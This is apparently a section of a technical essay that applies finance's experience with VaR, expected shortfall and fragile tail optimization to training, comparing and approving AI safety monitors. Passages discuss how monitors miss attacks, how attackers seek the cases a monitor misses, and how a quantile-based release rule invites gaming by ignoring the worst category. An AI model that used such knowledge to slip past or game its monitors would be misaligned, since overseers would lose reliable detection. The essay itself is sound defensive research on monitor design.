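- **CVaR** of the worst 5% of 2,000 examples also keeps their weights the same. It can switch weight only between examples near its cutoff, each of which has at most 1% of the total.
- **Tilted loss** at t = 1 changes the ratio of their weights by about 2%. At t = 500, which Muhamed and colleagues used for dictionaries, the ratio changes by a factor of about 22,000.
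- **Maximum loss** moves all the weight from one example to the other.

Maximum loss and strongly tilted loss should therefore be affected most, followed by CVaR with a very small tail. Group DRO should be fairly stable with large groups, since it averages over many examples, but less stable with small ones.

CVaR can also push the scores of many ambiguous inputs to 0.50, as earlier sections showed. If the deployed monitor's alarm threshold is close to that value, a tiny rounding error could change the verdict on all of them.

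## What finance learned from estimating and optimizing tails

Since the 1990s, banks have estimated the tail of their trading losses every working day and compared the estimates with actual results. Monitor developers have no comparable record, so finance offers the best evidence on what goes wrong when people rely on tail measures.

### From VaR to expected shortfall

In 1994 the bank J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, a method for estimating VaR from market prices. Its best-known version updates the variance of returns each day,

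new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²,

and takes 2.33 times the square root as the 99% VaR, as if returns followed a bell curve. The latest 30 days have about 84% of the weight, so a calm month is enough to produce a low estimate. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for bank capital, chose the daily 99% VaR for its 1996 rule on trading losses and let banks calculate it with their own models.

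The size of the losses beyond a 99% VaR depends on the shape of the tail. A bell curve and a curve with fatter tails (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) can be scaled to have the same 99% VaR. A loss of more than twice that VaR then occurs about one day in 600,000 under the bell curve, but about one day in 1,200, or once in five years of trading, under the fatter-tailed curve.

Banks and hedge funds lost heavily in August 1998, when Russia defaulted and the fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) recount in *Model Risk of Risk Models* that, after the crisis that began in 2007, critics said the VaR rules captured extreme losses poorly and were open to manipulation. In 2013 the Basel Committee proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, finance's name for CVaR. Under a bell curve the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34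 standard deviations. Under the fat-tailed curve, expected shortfall is about 7% higher than VaR.

Back-testing, the comparison of forecasts with actual losses, still uses VaR. A bank counts the days in the past 250 on which its loss exceeded the 99% VaR. Up to four are acceptable, five to nine can raise its capital requirement, and ten or more count as evidence against the model. If exceedances are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more. A model whose losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days instead of 1% still has a 44% chance of four or fewer. A loss just above the VaR also counts the same as one ten times as large. Averaging the worst 2.5% of losses would take their size into account, but a year contains only about six such days.

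Adoption of the new rules has been slow. The Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025) reports that the revised market-risk standards were in force in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. The Basel Committee (2026) said in March that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding Basel III standards or soon would, but that figure isn't specific to market risk. The European Union had already postponed its version by two years. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announced a softened version for three years from 1 January 2027, subject to objections from the Parliament or the Council. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted that the American proposal had no deadline.

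Even where the rules apply, a bank can choose a standardised approach, which uses a formula set by supervisors instead of the bank's own estimate of expected shortfall. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that BMO and UBS both did so. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, November 2026) reports that a planned reform would probably increase the use of internal models only slightly. Regulators' preference for expected shortfall is therefore weak evidence that it works well in practice.

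### Which measures a score can check

One objection to expected shortfall was that forecasts of it are hard to compare. A scoring rule compares forecasts by penalizing each one according to the loss that then occurs. A risk measure is elicitable if, under some scoring rule, its true value receives a lower average penalty than any other forecast.

The average is elicitable because it minimizes average squared error. VaR at 95% is also elicitable if the quantile is unique. Its scoring rule gives a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which the loss falls below the forecast.

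*Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) uses a test that goes back to a 1985 result by Osband. If a forecast has the lowest average penalty on each of two sets of losses, it also has the lowest on the combined set, because the combined penalty is an average of the two. An elicitable measure that equals 1.00 on each set must therefore equal 1.00 on the combined set.

CVaR fails this test. Suppose monitor E has a loss of 1.0 on every example in one test set. In a second set of equal size, it has a loss of 2.0 on 5% of the examples and zero on the rest. Monitor F has a loss of 1.1 on every example in both sets.

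| CVaR, worst tenth | First set | Second set | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Monitor F | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

In the combined set, a quarter of the losses in E's worst tenth are 2.0 and the rest are 1.0. E is therefore better on each set but worse on the two combined. This reversal can't happen with average loss. A developer who compares monitors by CVaR has to decide which data to pool before looking at the results.

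Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that expected shortfall (CVaR) isn't elicitable. Ziegel extended the result to all fixed mixtures of CVaRs except the average. The maximum isn't elicitable either, because a very rare large loss changes the maximum but hardly changes any average penalty. Tilted loss is elicitable because it is a function of the average of exp(t × loss), which a forecaster can be scored on.

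Certain expectiles are the only measures that are coherent, law-invariant and elicitable. An expectile is the forecast that minimizes squared error when losses above the forecast get extra weight. With nine times the weight on those losses, the expectile of monitor A from the first section is 1.05, between its average of 0.29 and its maximum of 2.0. In *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015) found too little reason to replace expected shortfall with expectiles. One drawback is that an expectile can show a benefit from diversification even when two positions always rise and fall together.

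### Comparing tail losses on held-out data

Elicitability concerns forecasts, so a developer can still measure two monitors' CVaR on the same held-out examples and prefer the monitor with the lower value. A developer can also still train on CVaR. In the formula from the first section, CVaR is the lowest value of the expression, and VaR is the cutoff c that achieves it. Training uses only that lowest value, so it doesn't require CVaR to be the best forecast, as elicitability does.

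The problem arises when someone forecasts future losses. In the previous section's exponential example, the CVaR of the worst 5% is about 4.0, and the VaR at 95% is about 3.0. Suppose one team forecasts a CVaR of 4.0 and another forecasts 3.0. If a reviewer scores both forecasts by squared error against the individual losses, the incorrect forecast of 3.0 scores better, with an average squared error of 5 compared with 10 for the correct one. A forecast of 1.0, the mean loss, would score best.

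The remedy is to ask for VaR and CVaR together. Tobias Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that some scoring rules make the correct pair the best forecast. For positive losses, one such rule is

score = [c + max(ℓ − c, 0)/(1 − α)]/e + log e,

where c is the forecast VaR, e is the forecast CVaR, ℓ is the actual loss and lower scores are better. Whatever e is, the average score is lowest when c is the true VaR, and the average of the expression in brackets is then the CVaR. This leaves CVaR/e + log e, which is lowest when e equals the CVaR.

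If both teams forecast the VaR correctly, the team with the right CVaR averages a score of 2.39, and the other averages 2.43. This gap is small compared with the variation between examples, so the reviewer needs about 530 examples, only about 26 of them in the tail, before the gap is twice its standard error.

Emmer and colleagues describe two other ways to check a forecast. In one, the reviewer first tests the VaR, then treats it as fixed and tests the average of the losses beyond it. An error in the first step carries over to the second. In the example, if the cutoff is 2.0 instead of 3.0, the losses beyond it average 3.0, so the second step favours the wrong forecast.

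They also propose replacing expected shortfall with four quantiles and testing each as a VaR. For the worst 5%, a developer might use the 95%, 96.25%, 97.5% and 98.75% quantiles. Out of 2,000 new losses, about 100, 75, 50 and 25 should exceed them, respectively. This check is simple but barely tests the most extreme losses. In the exponential example, the average of the four quantiles is 3.6, below the CVaR of 4.0.

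### Minimizing CVaR on 50 months of data

Errors in estimating a tail grow when someone uses the estimate to choose a portfolio. To test this, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) simulated monthly returns on five assets in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, basing them on five American stock indices between 1984 and 2009. They then chose the portfolio with either the lowest CVaR or the lowest variance in 50, 200 or 400 months of simulated data. Because they had generated the returns, they could also calculate each portfolio's true CVaR.

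They repeated this 50 times in each of three markets. In one, returns followed a bell curve. In the other two, a crash hit all assets at once in about one month in 20. Crash losses followed an exponential distribution in one of these markets and a power law, which has a fatter tail, in the other. The table shows the lowest and highest CVaR of the worst 1%, as a percentage of the investment.

| Market, months of data | True CVaR, variance minimized | True CVaR, CVaR minimized | CVaR in the investor's data |
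|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, 50 | 4.7–5.6 | 4.7–7.2 | 1.7–3.8 |
| Bell curve, 400 | 4.6–4.7 | 4.6–5.6 | 3.8–5.0 |
| Exponential crashes, 50 | 23.0–23.9 | 22.0–111.2 | 1.9–47.1 |
| Exponential crashes, 400 | 23.4–23.8 | 21.9–28.8 | 12.4–34.4 |
| Power-law crashes, 50 | 9.9–21.5 | 10.4–27.6 | 2.6–6.9 |
| Power-law crashes, 400 | 9.8–15.8 | 9.9–11.8 | 5.6–9.5 |

The last column refers to the portfolios that minimized CVaR. With 50 months of bell-curve data, no investor measured a CVaR above 3.8%, yet every portfolio's true CVaR was at least 4.7%. For portfolios picked without regard to CVaR, the measured value was only slightly too low on average, so most of the underestimate came from the optimization, which favours portfolios that happened to avoid losses in the months observed.

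The published version, *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), is subtitled "Coherent but fragile". That conclusion fits the smallest samples best. The worst 1% of 50 months is half a month, so CVaR is just the largest loss and the experiment tests worst-case optimization. With 400 months, the tail has four observations, and minimizing CVaR gave a narrower range than minimizing variance in the market with power-law crashes. But Lim and colleagues regard 50 months as the most realistic case, because investors rarely use data more than five years old.

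These results also compare CVaR with variance, which measures how much returns vary and uses every month of data. Average loss uses every example too, but the results don't compare it with CVaR.

Selecting a monitor by its measured CVaR causes the same optimistic bias. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a probe, all with losses that follow the exponential distribution above, and keeps the one with the lowest average loss on 2,000 validation examples. If the measurement errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, that version's measured average is about 6% too low. When the developer selects by CVaR instead, the measured CVaR is about 9% too low for the worst 5% of losses, 14% for the worst 1% and 32% for the worst 0.1%. Versions tested on the same examples share some of their errors, which reduces these figures. A fresh test set removes the bias from the reported result, but the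 developer may still have chosen a poor version.

### Portfolios with no best solution

Sometimes the optimization has no solution. Suppose an investor who may sell short minimizes the largest monthly loss over several months, and asset X did better than asset Y in every month. Selling another dollar of Y to buy X reduces the measured loss in every month, so the investor can reduce the largest loss without limit. If the two assets are equally good, the chance that one beats the other every month is 6% for five months and 0.2% for ten.

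Imre Kondor and co-authors studied this problem in larger portfolios. When returns are symmetric, minimizing the largest loss requires at least about twice as many months of data as there are assets. With 100 equally good assets, a solution almost never exists with 150 months of data, exists about 56% of the time with 200, and almost always exists with 300. The same arbitrage leaves CVaR and every other coherent measure without a minimum, because a change that lowers all the losses by at least some amount lowers the measure by at least that amount.

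A monitor's cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero, but a linear probe's weights can still grow without limit if some combination of activations gets every training label right. For the same mathematical reason, a portfolio has no best size if some combination of trades gains in every month. With random labels and 8,192 activations per example, the chance that such a combination of activations exists is one-half at about 16,384 examples. Real labels are easier to separate than random ones.

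Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda (2013) attribute the fragility of CVaR to the small share of observations that determine it. In *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, they propose robust optimization, which prepares for errors in the data. For example, let w be the list of portfolio positions, and suppose each month's list of returns could be wrong by a distance of up to r. The worst error raises every month's loss by r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w as a vector. By translation invariance, the CVaR also rises by r‖w‖, so preparing for such errors is equivalent to adding a penalty on large positions. For a linear probe, the corresponding penalty is the familiar one on large weights.

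### Risk models that disagree in a crisis

Danielsson and colleagues compared six common methods of estimating VaR from the previous 1,000 days of returns. Their "risk ratio" is the highest of the six estimates divided by the lowest, so it equals 1 if all the methods agree.

For the S&P 500, the ratio averaged 1.76 between 1974 and 2012. It reached 9.52 in the 1987 crash, 4.73 in the 1998 crisis and 6.74 during the 2007–2009 recession, but never exceeded 2.1 during the 2001 recession. At a ratio of 6.74, at least one method must be wrong by a factor of 2.6 or more, whatever the true VaR is. No method always gave the highest or lowest estimate, although the RiskMetrics type had the lowest average.

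Methods for estimating tail risk may agree in calm periods partly because analysts adopted them for their performance in such periods. The same could happen with monitors. Probes that developers select on the same validation set will tend to agree on similar data, but that agreement is weak evidence about how they will handle a new kind of attack. Disagreement is more informative, because the probes can't all be right.

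Replacing VaR with expected shortfall did not solve the problem. Under the 2013 proposal, the average ratio for the S&P 500 rose to 2.63. Most of the increase came from the proposal's use of overlapping ten-day periods, and the change to expected shortfall added only a little. When periods overlap, one extreme day appears in ten observations and looks more important than it is. Ten paraphrases of one attack have the same effect on a monitor's measured tail if the developer counts them as independent examples.

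### Meeting a VaR limit with larger losses

Traders can also respond to a limit in ways that defeat its purpose. Suppose a trader faces 100 equally likely outcomes. Without a limit, the trader would lose \$30 million in the worst outcome, \$15 million in each of the next four and less than \$10 million in the rest. A new rule caps the 99% VaR at \$10 million. The trader can comply by insuring only against the four \$15 million losses, because the 99% VaR excludes the worst outcome. If the insurance costs \$0.5 million whatever happens, the largest possible loss rises to \$30.5 million.

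Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, prove that a wide range of investors with a binding VaR limit do best by leaving the worst outcomes uninsured. Insurance costs most in those outcomes because money is scarcest. When a large loss occurs, it is therefore larger than it would have been without the limit. A limit on the expected size of losses avoids this problem. For reasonable settings, expected losses can be several times larger under a VaR limit than under a limit on expected losses.

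Basak and Shapiro suggest that this could help explain the losses of August 1998, but their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish what individual banks did. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the effect is weaker when prices can jump suddenly, because that risk pushes investors with a VaR limit towards insuring against losses in more outcomes.

A release rule for monitors can create the same incentive. Suppose a company approves a monitor if it misses less than 10% of attacks in at least 19 of 20 categories. The current version misses 60% in one category, 15% in three others and less than 10% in the rest. The easiest way to pass is to improve the three categories at 15% and ignore the one at 60%. The monitor would still pass if retraining raised the miss rate in that category to 70%. Any quantile target can create this incentive, even if the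 training objective is average loss.

### Where monitors differ from banks

A bank learns its loss each day, whether or not its model was right. A developer hears about some false alarms from users but may never find out about a missed attack. Counting exceedances therefore works for false alarms, but testing for misses requires attacks that the developer has planted or found by other means. However, a developer can run two monitors on the same stored sessions as often as necessary, which removes much of the noise from the comparison.

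Developers can also collect or generate more failures, whereas investors can't produce more market crashes. But a probe has far more parameters than the portfolios in these experiments. With 400 months of data, Lim and colleagues had four tail observations to estimate five portfolio weights. A developer with 10,000 examples has 500 in the worst 5%, but a linear probe may have 8,192 weights. Matching the portfolio's ratio of tail observations to weights would take about 131,000 examples in total. The probe needs fewer if training penalizes large weights or if only a few directions in the activations matter for the task. Generated attacks help only to the extent that they differ from one another and resemble what attackers will try.

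A safety monitor's largest losses often come from wrong labels, so one argument from finance for worrying less about outliers doesn't apply. Emmer and colleagues dismiss much of the concern about outliers because large losses in finance and insurance actually happened, and insurers may even record large claims more accurately than small ones.

People adapt to both financial risk models and AI safety monitors. Danielsson and colleagues argue that risk models fail partly because they treat crises as coming from outside the market, when traders' behaviour helps to create them. Attackers threaten a monitor more directly, since they look for the cases it misses.
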